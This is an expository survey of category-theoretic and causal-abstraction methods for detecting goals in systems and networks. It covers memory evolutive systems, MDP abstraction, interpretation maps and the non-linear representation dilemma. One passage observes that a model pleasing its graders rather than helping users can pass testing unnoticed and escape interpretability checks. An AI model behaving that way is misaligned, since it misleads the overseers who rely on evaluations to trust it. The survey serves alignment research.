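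A component is then a sequence of objects, one for each moment of its life, connected by the transitions. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch compare this to pointing out the same person in two snapshots of a group. The functor records the match between the snapshots but doesn't explain what happened in between.

### How components bind

A pattern is a selection of objects with some chosen arrows between them. A collective link from a pattern to an object X consists of one arrow fᵢ from each member i to X. For every chosen arrow x from member i to member j, going straight from i to X must equal going through j, so fᵢ = fⱼ∘x. The colimit of the pattern is an object C with its own collective link (cᵢ) from the pattern, such that for any collective link (fᵢ) to any object X, there is exactly one arrow f from C to X with fᵢ = f∘cᵢ for every i. C can therefore stand in for the whole pattern in its collective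 links to other objects.

In a small example, the objects are whole numbers, and there is one arrow from m to n whenever m divides n. A collective link from the pattern {4, 6} then leads to a common multiple of 4 and 6. The colimit is the least common multiple, 12, because 12 divides every other common multiple.

In a hierarchical category, the objects fall into levels numbered from 0, and every object above level 0 is the colimit of at least one pattern from the level below. These are part-whole levels, like employees, departments and companies.

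The hierarchy changes through complexification, which starts from a strategy listing components to add, components to remove, patterns to bind and bound objects to split. Complexification carries out the strategy and changes the category only as much as the strategy requires. Suppose the only numbers available are 4, 6, 24 and 36. The pattern {4, 6} has two common multiples, 24 and 36, but neither divides the other, so the pattern has no colimit. A strategy that binds the pattern adds a new object in the place of the missing 12, with arrows to it from 4 and 6 and arrows from it to 24 and 36.

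*Anticipation in MES* (Ehresmann, 2017) gives the general theorem that every such strategy has a most economical result. If two patterns play the same role in the old category, the construction assigns them the same new object.

### Complex links

An object that binds several different patterns can perform its function in several ways. Biologists call this degeneracy, and it is common in living things. *A mathematical approach to resilience* (2020) contrasts degenerate parts, which differ in structure but perform the same function, with the redundancy engineers usually get by duplicating a part. In the categorical terms of *Interfacing biology, category theory and mathematical statistics* (2020), two patterns can perform the same function if they have the same collective links.

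Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch's multiplicity principle requires objects of this kind at every level above the lowest. It also requires that one object can take part in several patterns with different colimits. The consequences of the principle depend on how bound objects interact.

Suppose object A binds a pattern P and object B binds a pattern Q. A cluster from P to Q is a set of arrows in which every member of P has at least one arrow to a member of Q. The set must be as large as possible while staying consistent with the links inside both patterns. Every cluster binds into a single arrow from A to B, called a simple link. Interactions between the members of P and Q fully account for this link.

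Suppose that B also binds a second pattern, R, and that no cluster makes Q and R equivalent. A simple link from A enters B through Q, and another simple link leaves B through R and goes to an object C, which binds a pattern S. These links compose to give an arrow from A to C. But the clusters behind them don't compose, because the first ends at Q and the second starts at R, so there may be no cluster from P to S. In that case the arrow from A to C is a complex link.

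Divisibility provides an example, in which each number is the least common multiple of every pattern listed beside it.

| Object | Number | Patterns that the object binds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | P = {6, 7} |
| B | 210 | Q = {6, 35} and R = {10, 21} |
| C | 420 | S = {20, 21} |

The link from A to B is simple, because 6 divides 6 and 7 divides 35. The link from B to C is also simple, because 10 divides 20 and 21 divides itself. Their composite is the arrow from 42 to 420. But 6 divides neither 20 nor 21, so no cluster connects P to S.

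Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch conclude that a complex link depends on the lower level as a whole. The link exists because the clusters Q and R have the same colimit. Establishing this requires comparing their collective links to every other object, and neither cluster contains that information.

The example also shows that whether a link is simple or complex can depend on the choice of patterns. The pattern {6, 7, 20} also has 420 as its least common multiple, and P connects to it because 6 and 7 are both members. In an ordering such as divisibility, some larger pattern always makes a complex link simple. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch are mainly interested in links that stay complex whichever lower-level patterns one chooses. Such links can exist only in categories where two objects may have several different arrows between them.

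These stronger links determine whether a level is needed. Suppose a company binds its departments and each department binds its employees. If every link between departments is simple, we can combine all the employees, the links inside each department and the clusters between departments into one large pattern. The company is the colimit of this pattern, so the departments are only a convenient grouping. If some of the links are complex, it may be impossible to build the company from its employees in one step. This theorem identifies one source of the shortfall that a lax functor allows between the parts and the whole.

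Similarly, two successive rounds of complexification don't always reduce to one, because the second may bind a pattern containing a complex link that the first created.

### Where the goals are

Complexification carries out a strategy but doesn't select one. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch introduced co-regulators in 1989 to fill this gap. A co-regulator is a small group of components of the same level that act together, such as a company's board or the neurons that respond to colour. It works in steps, and each step has four phases that may overlap:

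1. The co-regulator forms a landscape, which is its own partial and possibly distorted picture of the system.
2. It selects a strategy on this landscape, with help from the system's memory.
3. It sends commands to the components that can carry the strategy out.
4. At the start of the next step, it compares the result with what it anticipated.

The landscape is a category. Its objects are components as they appear through their links to the co-regulator, and a "distortion functor" maps each appearance back to its component. The anticipated result is the complexification of the landscape by the chosen strategy. A comparison functor from this anticipated result to the next landscape detects errors.

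If something interrupts the step, or the objectives aren't met, the co-regulator has a fracture. Many fractures result from bad timing. Signals must reach the co-regulator in much less time than a step takes, and the components it relies on must last much longer than the step. A manager who gets reports within a day can plan a month at a time if staff stay for years. A predator may fail to catch fast prey because signals about the prey's position arrive too late at the parts of its brain that control movement.

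Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch also use these constraints to explain ageing. As damage slows communication at low levels, co-regulators at higher and higher levels lengthen their steps to compensate. But a step can't outlast the components it depends on, so eventually this stops working, and errors build up until the organism dies.

Memory evolutive systems have advantages as an account of goals. A strategy is a list of changes to a category, so objectives are the same kind of object at every level. A co-regulator can impose a strategy on a lower one, and co-regulators at different levels can conflict. Kulveit wanted a formalism that could express both.

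However, the model doesn't include a function that picks a co-regulator's strategy given its landscape. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch only list what the co-regulator takes into account, including its constraints, its last result and the strategies it used in similar situations. In an open game, the selection function picks the strategy. A co-regulator can include such a function, but the modeller has to supply it.

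### When strategies conflict

All the co-regulators act on one system. If their strategies are compatible, the system carries out all of them. If not, a process called the interplay keeps as many objectives as possible, which causes fractures for the co-regulators whose objectives are dropped.

Suppose that one co-regulator in a company has the objective of binding Ann and Bob into a team, another has the objective of removing Bob, and a third has the objective of binding Cara and Dev. The company can form Cara and Dev's team either way, but it can't both put Bob in a team and remove him. Which of these two objectives the company carries out depends on the co-regulators' weights, which depend on their levels and the lengths of their steps. If Bob stays, the company forms two new teams, although no co-regulator had planned for both.

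Ehresmann and Simeonov, in *WLIMES, The Wandering LIMES*, call the result a "best compromise". Like the strategies that went into it, it is a list of changes, so it has the right type to be a goal of the whole system, but nothing in the model pursues it as a goal. No landscape represents the whole system to itself, so the compromise can't be selected on the basis of one, and only co-regulators have fractures. The compromise is therefore an outcome of the whole system, and only the co-regulators have goals.

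This outcome is also harder to compute than the Nash product of an open game, because Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch give no formula for the weights or for the interplay. Even someone who knew every co-regulator's strategy would need further assumptions to calculate the compromise.

Co-regulators don't form a strict hierarchy, as Ehresmann and Simeonov explain, and a high-level one doesn't bind those below it. The highest co-regulator, such as the company's board, therefore doesn't by itself set the goal of the whole, because it competes with the others. The board also takes longer steps, so its picture of the lower levels becomes less accurate during each step. Once enough small changes have built up to cause a fracture, the board may change its own strategy and impose a new one on the departments.

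New levels can form without new objectives. In Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch's example, a child learning to walk first combines simple movements to stand up and move a leg forward, and later combines the resulting strategies into steps. Repetition strengthens these patterns until each acquires a colimit, which the memory stores as a record. The child gains a new, higher-level ability but may use it for the same purposes as crawling.

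For a new higher-level objective to form, an existing or new co-regulator would have to start selecting strategies that concern the new level. The objective would be new in a strong sense if it bound a pattern containing a recently formed complex link, because nobody could have stated it in the earlier category. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch say that new co-regulators can form when emerging components and links regroup. They don't say which regroupings produce a co-regulator and which produce only another component.

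For brains, *Anticipation in MES* describes an "archetypal core", which is closer to shared values. The core is a hub of frequently recalled records that combine knowledge and past experiences with emotions and values. Loops of strong complex links keep it active, and it drives higher processes such as creativity and anticipation. The construction describes how these records are connected, but it doesn't explain what makes one of them a value and another just a memory.

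### What the transitions preserve

The model has a good account of how a component survives changes to its parts. A cell remains the same cell while its molecules are replaced, because the transition functor can track the cell even after its original molecules have gone. The stability span measures how long a single lower-level pattern binds the component. If a committee's founders keep it going for two years before one of them leaves, and no other group could have done so for longer, its initial stability span is two years, even if the committee lasts for decades.

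The transition functor provides no comparable guarantee about objectives. It can track a co-regulator from one step to the next, but the co-regulator selects a new strategy each time, and the new strategy need not resemble the old one. For example, a committee founded to build a bridge could keep all its members but come to oppose building it, and every transition would still preserve identities and composition.

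A strategy is somewhat easier to track once the memory has stored it, because its record is a component that the transitions can track. The record also has an identity independent of how it formed, and the system can carry out the strategy through any of the patterns the record binds. An action can therefore survive a change in the machinery that performs it. *Role of Multipticity for Emergence and Anticipation in Memory Evolutive Systems* (Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch, 2014) traces both emergence and anticipation to this flexibility.

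But an animal can store a strategy without pursuing it. A hungry animal that sees prey begins to hunt, and a well-fed one doesn't, even if both remember how. So if we found the record of how to hunt intact after a period of learning, we would know that the animal could still hunt, but not whether it still wanted to.

Guaranteeing that an objective persists would require a further condition, similar to the one for natural transformations. Carrying a landscape forward in time and then selecting a strategy would have to give the same result as selecting the strategy first and then carrying it forward. The model can't state this condition because it has no selection rule. Transitions are also only partial, so the condition wouldn't apply to a strategy involving components that no longer exist.

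### Reception and attempts to make it compute

The fullest account of the theory is the book *Memory Evolutive Systems: Hierarchy, Emergence, Cognition* (2007). In a foreword to the journal *Axiomathes*, Poli (2009) announced a discussion of it, with replies from the authors. Several mathematicians were sympathetic. Ronald Brown welcomed the use of colimits to describe how complex systems are organised, and of categories that vary with time. He also related colimits to communication, which he argued needs symbolic representations. Kainen (2009), in *On the Ehresmann–Vanbremeersch theory and mathematical biology*, compared the theory with other mathematical approaches to biology. Baas (2009), in *Extended memory evolutive systems in a hyperstructure context*, called the work impressive and proposed extending it by replacing arrows with a more general notion of bond.

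Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch (2009), in *Some comments on the reviews*, discussed suggested improvements and answered critics of using category theory for living systems. Ten years earlier, they had argued that more familiar mathematics was insufficient. They said differential equations can describe one step of a co-regulator, but only "locally and temporarily", because a series of complexifications may not reduce to a single one. If they are right, there is good reason not to expect one equation for the whole system. This also makes the model hard to test, since the model predicts little about the long run.

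Ehresmann and Simeonov acknowledge that the method is "still more qualitative than quantitative" and that, except in the version for brains, it doesn't explain what makes a link active at a given time. They propose combining it with Simeonov's Wandering Logic Intelligence, a design for computer networks in which mobile packets carry code that can reconfigure the machines they visit. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) see this combination as, in principle, a step towards modelling systems that modify themselves. They describe its applications in neuroscience and medicine as preliminary.

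Abramsky and colleagues also object that complexification uses "externally parameterised dynamics". The times that index the categories come from outside the system, whereas they want a theory in which living systems generate their own time by referring to themselves. This objection matters less for the persistence of goals, since a neural network's training also runs in steps that engineers count from outside. A more serious problem is that the mathematics also takes the strategy as given.

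As a result, the model has no learning rule comparable to gradient descent. Complexification produces a new category only after someone has listed the changes. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch describe learning as trial and error, and for brains they cite Hebb's rule that a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. They don't use these ideas to derive which patterns will bind after a particular experience.

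Mitavskiy, Tuci and colleagues (2013) do give a definite rule in *Geiringer Theorems*. Their algorithm counts how often one kind of situation follows another in simulated trials, then sends simulated agents through the resulting graph and averages the payoffs they reach. If an action has averaged 4 over three journeys and the fourth earns 8, its average rises to 5. They suggest that situations could correspond to colimits of neurons, and actions to collective links from these colimits to groups of neurons that control movement. But the rule comes from work on reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, and they don't test the analogy with memory evolutive systems.

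Mesón, Carlevaro and Vericat (2018) instead try to make the hierarchy numerical in *Hierarchical evolutive systems, fuzzy categories and the living single cell*. They call the original operations "mainly descriptive" and give every arrow a degree of membership between 0 and 1. A composite gets the lower of its two arrows' values, so arrows with values of 0.9 and 0.4 compose to one with 0.4. A point in N-dimensional space then represents a category with N possible arrows, and an equation describes how the point moves over time. They apply this to a cell with three levels. They don't know the true equation, so they generalise an existing one and propose setting its parameters to keep the cell at the edge of chaos. This makes the system easier to compute, but the equation replaces the strategies, which were the part of the model most like goals.

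Other researchers asked what a simulated network of spiking neurons would need to implement the full model. They concluded that its dynamics could be rich enough if spike timing changed its connections. More recently, *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) cited memory evolutive systems and invited category theorists to supply the theory for its own architecture, which connects sensing with movement.

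None of this work tests the model on a trained network. To do so, researchers would have to choose the objects, such as neurons or the subcomponents that parameter decomposition finds, and decide when two paths between them count as the same arrow. For brains, Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch treat two paths between the same neurons as equal if they have the same weight, which combines the strength and delay of the signal. A different choice could give different colimits, and therefore different levels.

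The researcher would then have to find the co-regulators, perhaps by causing fractures. If part of an AI system has an objective, it should respond when its actions don't have the anticipated result, so the researcher could interfere with the result and see whether that part changes its strategy. This might work for an agent that acts over many steps, but it is less suitable for a single pass through a network, where a layer sends its output forward and gets no feedback until the next round of training.

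## Maps between levels of description

To find a co-regulator, or anything else with an objective, in a trained network, a researcher has to connect the network's activations and weights to a coarser account in terms of things like targets and errors. The usual test of the connection is whether changing the network and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then making the matching change in the coarser account. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) calls this agreement interventional consistency. The two routes form the sides of a square, which commutes if they give the same result.

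### One coarse variable in a small network

Suppose a small network monitors a room. Its inputs are the target temperature t, the actual temperature r, and whether the door is open, d. Each is 0 or 1. Two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, t − r) and h₂ = max(0, r − t)

so h₁ is on when the room is too cold and h₂ is on when it is too warm. The output is an alarm level, y = h₁ + h₂ + d.

A coarse model of this network replaces the hidden units with one variable, M, which is 1 if the room is off target and 0 otherwise. Its output is y = M + d. The summary map τ sends (h₁, h₂) to 1 if either unit is on and to 0 if both are off.

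When the room is too warm and the door is shut, the hidden units are (0, 1) and the alarm level is 1. The table compares two interventions in this case.

| | Switch both units off | Switch h₁ on, leave h₂ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units afterwards | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Network's output | 0 | 2 |
| M, according to the summary | 0 | 1 |
| Coarse model's output | 0 | 1 |
| Does the square commute? | Yes | No |

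The intervention on h₁ alone fails because it creates a state that no input can produce, in which the room is both too cold and too warm. We could make the square commute by letting M take the value 2, but then M would no longer mean "off target".

Researchers often use interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. In this network, copying both hidden units together always commutes, because every input gives (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). Copying h₁ alone from a cold room into a warm one produces the failure in the table. So the network represents "off target" in the pair of units but not in either unit alone.

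M also isn't a goal. This network signals that the room is off target but does nothing to correct the temperature, although a thermostat could contain the same two units.

### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define abstraction in terms of queries, such as "what is the output, given the inputs, if someone sets M?" A model is a functor that assigns a process to each query. For a causal model, the process is a table of probabilities. If Q_H is a query about the coarse model and Q_L is the matching query about the detailed one, they require

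τ∘Q_L = Q_H∘τ

Answering the detailed query and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then answering the coarse query. Each τ summarises the variables at one end of the query. This is the condition for a natural transformation, with queries as the arrows.

An abstraction can match queries in either direction. A downward abstraction translates each coarse query into a detailed one, for example "set M" into "set h₁ and h₂". An upward abstraction translates specific detailed interventions into coarse ones, for example "set both units to 0" into "set M to 0". This translation is partial, so "set h₁ to 1" may have no coarse counterpart. Lorenz and Tull observe that researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but argue that the downward form is more fundamental. In the room example, the downward form is stricter because the equation must hold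 for every value of the pair, which it does only if we exclude (1, 1).

They also define a stronger kind of abstraction that applies to individual mechanisms as well as queries. A mechanism is the rule that determines one variable from its direct causes. In the room example, one square compares the two rules for finding M from t and r, and another compares the two for finding y. Englberger and Dhami (2025) had independently arrived at much the same condition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, although Lorenz and Tull say that the definition there needs a correction. Under the stronger condition, it is enough to check the mechanisms, because every query about the coarse model is a composite of its mechanisms. If each mechanism's square commutes, the squares for all the queries do too. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this condition.

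Abstractions also compose, so an abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction of the original model. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa use this to connect the causal models of several agents that observe the same system at different resolutions. They built a trading system of five agents from real industry returns and recovered the maps between the agents' models with high precision.

The details a summary may discard depend on what the variable affects. M can merge "too cold" with "too warm" because both raise the alarm by 1. A variable for a controller that heats in one case and cools in the other can't merge them, because the controller needs to distinguish the two. Englberger and Dhami also give a version that merges values according to their causes. In their example, two advertisements influence 100 voters, and one can replace a group of voters by its total vote if the advertisements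 affect the individual votes only through that total.

A layer of a trained network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Englberger and Dhami consider three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional plane. Turning up all three equally leaves the layer's state unchanged, because the movements cancel out. They represent this with a lax functor. Every setting of the three concepts gives a state of the layer, but a researcher can't recover the setting from the state. If a network stored several goals in this way, strengthening one would also change the others.

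### When optimal policies carry over

Unlike a causal model, a Markov decision process (MDP) contains a goal. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a reward for each action. An optimal policy earns the most reward on average, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

A map from a detailed MDP to a coarse one has a function f on states and, for each state s, a function g_s from the actions at s to coarse actions. With finitely many states and actions, optimal policies carry over if the following conditions hold:

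- Matching actions earn the same reward, so R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)).
- The coarse probability of moving to a state c equals the total probability of moving to any detailed state that f sends to c.
- Every coarse action at f(s) comes from at least one action at s.
- Both problems use the same γ.

The proof uses the one-step lookahead of reinforcement learning. Suppose the best plans of k steps are worth the same in s as in f(s). Matching actions then earn the same reward and lead to states of equal value, so they are equally good first moves in plans of k + 1 steps. Neither problem has a better action that the other lacks, so the values agree for plans of any length, and any detailed action that maps to an optimal coarse action is optimal.

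For example, a robot stands in a corridor with squares numbered from −2 to 2. It can move left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching either end, which ends the run. The coarse problem includes only the robot's distance from the middle, and its actions are "outwards" and "inwards". "Outwards" means right at square 1 and left at square −1, so the map on actions has to depend on the state. All four conditions hold, so "always go outwards" is optimal in both problems.

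If the right-hand end is worth 10 instead, the movements still match but the rewards don't. With γ = 0.9, a robot at square −1 earns 1 by going outwards, whereas crossing to the other end is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A coarse description can therefore predict the effects of every action without preserving the goal.

Small errors in the rewards cause a bounded loss in value. If matching rewards differ by at most δ, and the other conditions hold, a policy's value changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). The policy from the coarse problem then falls short of the best detailed policy by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). This bound is large for an agent that looks far ahead. With δ = 0.1, it is 2 when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99.

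The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Doubling every reward in the detailed problem breaks the reward condition but leaves the same policies optimal. So even a perfect record of an optimal policy doesn't determine the rewards.

*Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Georgios Bakirtzis, Michail Savvas and Ufuk Topcu, 2022) treats MDPs as the objects of a category and builds large tasks from small ones, mainly using pushouts, which are colimits that glue two objects along a shared part. It also chains tasks so that finishing one leaves the agent able to start the next, and the same framework covers symmetries and safety requirements. The maps between descriptions can therefore also relate a task to its parts.

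Gluing doesn't generally preserve optimal policies, though. Suppose room A has a button that earns 1 and ends the run, room B has a prize of 10, and they share a doorway. The best policy in room A alone is to press the button, but in the glued building a patient agent should walk through the doorway and collect the prize. The map that places room A inside the building preserves its movements and rewards, but the doorway now has new actions, which violates the condition that every action in the target problem come from one in the source. Anyone who trains skills on separate tasks and then joins the tasks has to check the objective again.

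### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Unlike an MDP, a physical system doesn't come with rewards. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor introduced interpretation maps in 2021 to say when one can treat a system's physical states as beliefs. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden fact. Whoever interprets the system also supplies a model of how the hidden fact produces the system's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if another square commutes, meaning that letting the system process an input and then reading off its belief gives the same result as reading off the belief first and updating it by Bayes' rule.

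A machine stores a whole number n, which starts at 0. It adds 1 when it detects a red ball and subtracts 1 when it detects a blue one. We can interpret n as a belief about which of two urns the balls come from, where urn A gives red two-thirds of the time and urn B gives red one-third of the time. Each red ball should double the odds on A and each blue ball should halve them, so it is consistent to interpret n as odds of 2ⁿ to 1 on A.

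*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't observe the state directly and has to act on its beliefs. A machine solves a POMDP if it can be consistently interpreted as having beliefs about the POMDP's hidden states and its outputs are optimal given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine together with the POMDP an agent.

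Suppose the counting machine also names an urn after each ball, and names A only when n is at least 2. This is optimal if a correct "A" earns 1 and a correct "B" earns 3, because naming A is then the better choice only when the odds on A exceed 3 to 1. At n = 1 the odds are 2 to 1, and at n = 2 they are 4 to 1. So we can interpret the machine as an agent that cares more about identifying B.

The urns and rewards do not have to exist. Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs and goals be consistent, which depends on the machine and not on its environment, so an agent can reason correctly from a false model of the world. Dennett tests whether interpreting a system as an agent is useful, whereas Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know the system's physical dynamics and check whether such an interpretation fits them.

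The definition requires exact Bayesian updating. If the counter can't go above 5, the interpretation fails, because another red ball at 5 should raise the odds from 32 to 64 but leaves the state unchanged. A trained network is very unlikely to update exactly, so the definition doesn't yet apply to most of the systems that safety researchers study.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead ignores internal states and interprets only the behaviour that an outside observer can see. Two machines that behave identically therefore get the same interpretations, whatever they are made of. The drawback is that evidence from inside a machine can't help to choose between interpretations.

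### Must a successful regulator contain a model?

An old slogan of cybernetics is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The internal model principle in control theory is a family of theorems that make this precise. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates a version by Hepburn and Wonham in categorical terms.

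For systems without inputs, M models X if some function μ maps the states of X onto all the states of M and commutes with time, meaning that letting X take a step and then applying μ gives the same result as applying μ and then letting M take a step. M is then a coarse description of X, but it can also be a physical system, such as a controller.

Suppose a lamp must be on in the evening and at night, and off in the morning and afternoon. If its controller gets no outside input, it needs a clock with four states. Two states aren't enough, because "on" must be followed by "on" after the evening but by "off" after the night. The four-state clock models the cycle of the day, because advancing the day and then finding the matching clock state gives the same result as finding the matching clock state and then advancing the clock.

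The general theorem concerns an environment, a controller, and a plant, which is the thing the controller acts on. It assumes that the whole system, whatever state it starts in, eventually enters the target states and stays there, and that from then on the controller runs without responding to the plant. Baltieri and colleagues show that the controller is then a model of the whole regulated system. To conclude that it models the environment specifically, Hepburn and Wonham also need to assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate.

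The assumption about not responding is also strong. A thermostat that keeps a room within a degree of its target has to keep reacting to draughts, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The model that the theorem guarantees may also be trivial, because if the controller settles into a single state, mapping everything to that state satisfies the definition.

In a new result, Baltieri and colleagues connect these models to interpretation maps by proving that every model of this kind gives a consistent Bayesian interpretation. They work with possibilities instead of probabilities, so a belief is the set of states that might be the true one. A controller state represents the set of world states that μ sends to it. The lamp's clock doesn't record the day of the week, so its evening state represents the belief that it is evening on one of seven days. When the clock advances, this becomes the belief that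 it is night on one of seven days. The interpretation is limited because the beliefs change with time but never in response to an observation.

The theorem also starts with a set of target states and concludes that a successful controller contains a model, so it doesn't let us infer the goal from the model. For example, finding a clock inside a device doesn't tell us what the device is for, because the same clock could turn a lamp on at night or by day.

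### Too many maps

The counting machine has more than one consistent interpretation. If urn A gives red three-quarters of the time and urn B gives red one-quarter of the time, each red ball triples the odds on A, so odds of 3ⁿ to 1 are also consistent. Naming A only from n = 2 is then optimal if a correct "B" earns 5, because odds of 3 to 1 are too low to justify naming A, but 9 to 1 is high enough. One interpretation gives the machine stronger beliefs and a stronger preference for identifying B than the other does. Both predict the same internal states and outputs, so no experiment on the machine can distinguish between them.

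An even more trivial interpretation works for any machine. We can pick a hidden fact that never changes and has no effect on the inputs, and assign the same belief about it to every internal state. This satisfies Bayes' rule, which requires that the belief never change.

Neural networks have a similar problem, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Concepts in a network often don't line up with individual neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer's activations with an invertible alignment map, intervene on the transformed values, and transform them back. They typically use a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit it becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

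- There are at most countably many inputs.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Each layer can produce every output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the theorem works because a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm's variable would be, and store it in a separate place. The map then does the computation that we meant to attribute to the network. The theorem doesn't apply to the room network, which loses information about the input because its hidden units are (0, 0) both when t and r are 0 and when they are 1. It probably does apply to most large networks. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep all the information about the input, if one ignores rounding.

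Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that can't do the task, which their theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and has to predict the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. The researchers measured how often the network's output after an interchange intervention matched the algorithm's. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models scored 100%. Non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task, though less accurately. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model scored close to 100% only once it was fully trained.

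A smaller experiment used a network that takes two pairs of inputs and detects when the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the relevant variables are in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the difference between the layers disappeared, so a claim about where a network stores a variable can depend on the type of map used.

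The theorem proves only that a map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues call the map's construction a form of extreme overfitting. In the smaller experiment, one algorithm, which just copies the first input and then computes the answer, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that wasn't powerful enough.

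The algorithm must also give the same outputs as the network. This rules out goals that would have led to different behaviour on the inputs in question, but not goals that would have led to the same behaviour on all of them. Safety researchers most want to tell apart goals of this second kind. For example, a model that tries to help its users and one that tries to please whoever is grading it may give the same answers throughout testing. With unrestricted maps, an algorithm with either goal could count as a causal abstraction of the same network.

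### Which maps to allow

Category theory can express a restriction on maps but doesn't determine which restriction to use. If the target category contains every function, the components of a natural transformation can be arbitrarily complicated. If it contains only linear maps, finding a natural transformation is much more informative. The choice depends on a hypothesis about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. They describe a dilemma in which we may miss real structure if we allow only linear maps, but can find structure that isn't there if we allow any map.

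A compromise is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's activations. They tried subtracting what a probe could have memorised, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, this work never settled the question. Testing maps on unseen inputs also helps, but the maps that scored 100% on random networks had passed such a test.

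D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, add a requirement in the opposite direction. Translating the coarse model into the detailed one and then summarising it again must return the coarse model unchanged. They use this to learn linear abstractions from observations alone, including brain data. The learned map still isn't unique, because for normally distributed variables with mean zero, reversing its sign fits the data equally well. That may be harmless for a variable like brain activity, but if the variable were how much a system values something, reversing the sign would turn wanting it into wanting to avoid it. Determining the right sign would require an intervention or prior knowledge.

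Restricting the goals might do more than restricting the maps. Every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so we learn nothing about a policy by finding some reward that fits it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness intended to be easier to compute than earlier rigorous definitions. It tests whether a policy is unusually likely to result from optimising a reward, particularly a sparse one, which is close to zero in most states. The score is the probability of getting the policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. If both origins were equally likely beforehand, a score of 9 means there is a 90% chance that the policy came from optimisation.

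Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate such probabilities in 10,000 small MDPs. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which optimised policies did less often. They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the loss on one token, ten tokens or all tokens in each text. A classifier trained on the models' activations ranked the models in the right order on a second set of problems.

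This is some evidence that optimisation for a sparse target leaves traces. But the language model experiment detects how the researchers computed the loss, which is quite different from detecting a goal. The score also measures how goal-directed a policy is without identifying its goal, and Xu and Rivera don't provide maps connecting scores at different levels.

### High-actuation spaces

All the maps above start from a fixed detailed description, such as a network's activations. Researchers in High-Actuation Spaces, a programme led by Sahil K, doubt that future AI systems will have one. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, they expect that methods such as probes won't transfer if AI moves to different hardware, and that complex minds could change their goals in ways that no description of the hardware would predict. They hope to infer goals from a "telic DAG" that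 doesn't depend on the substrate, and to use category theory to guarantee that this abstraction is valid. The review estimates that one to ten people work on the programme full time.

The fullest description of the telic DAG is in a Manifund funding proposal, *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality*, which grew out of a project at AI Safety Camp 2024. A causal DAG is a diagram with no loops in which an arrow from x to y means that x causes y. In a telic DAG, the nodes are goals, values or commitments, and the arrow means that x is instrumental for y. For example, "buy flour" points to "bake bread", which points to "feed the family". The proposal says that telic decoupling occurs when one part of the system, whose nodes all serve a shared objective, separates from the objectives of the rest. Alignment would then consist of preventing telic decoupling.

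The plan was to take an existing categorical theory of causal models and reverse its arrows. The proposal allowed about four months for this and stated that there was no clear method. One difficulty comes from two operations in categories for causal models. The first copies a value, because one cause can have several effects, and the second discards a value. Reversing the arrows turns copying into merging two things into one, and discarding into producing something from nothing. Neither reversed operation has an obvious meaning for goals, and both would need one before the theory could describe instrumentality.

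In its proposal, the programme promised theorems, worked examples and, if the formalism proved impossible, a published negative result. The research list of Groundless, as the programme is now called, includes none of these. It includes a 12,700-word position paper, accepted by the ILIAD conference, on why safety methods may fail when the substrate changes, as well as workshop reports, prototypes of software interfaces and many hours of recorded talks. *Visualizing a Platform for Live World Models* presents the prototype closest to the original plan, which lets people modify formal causal models and translate between them but does not work with goals.

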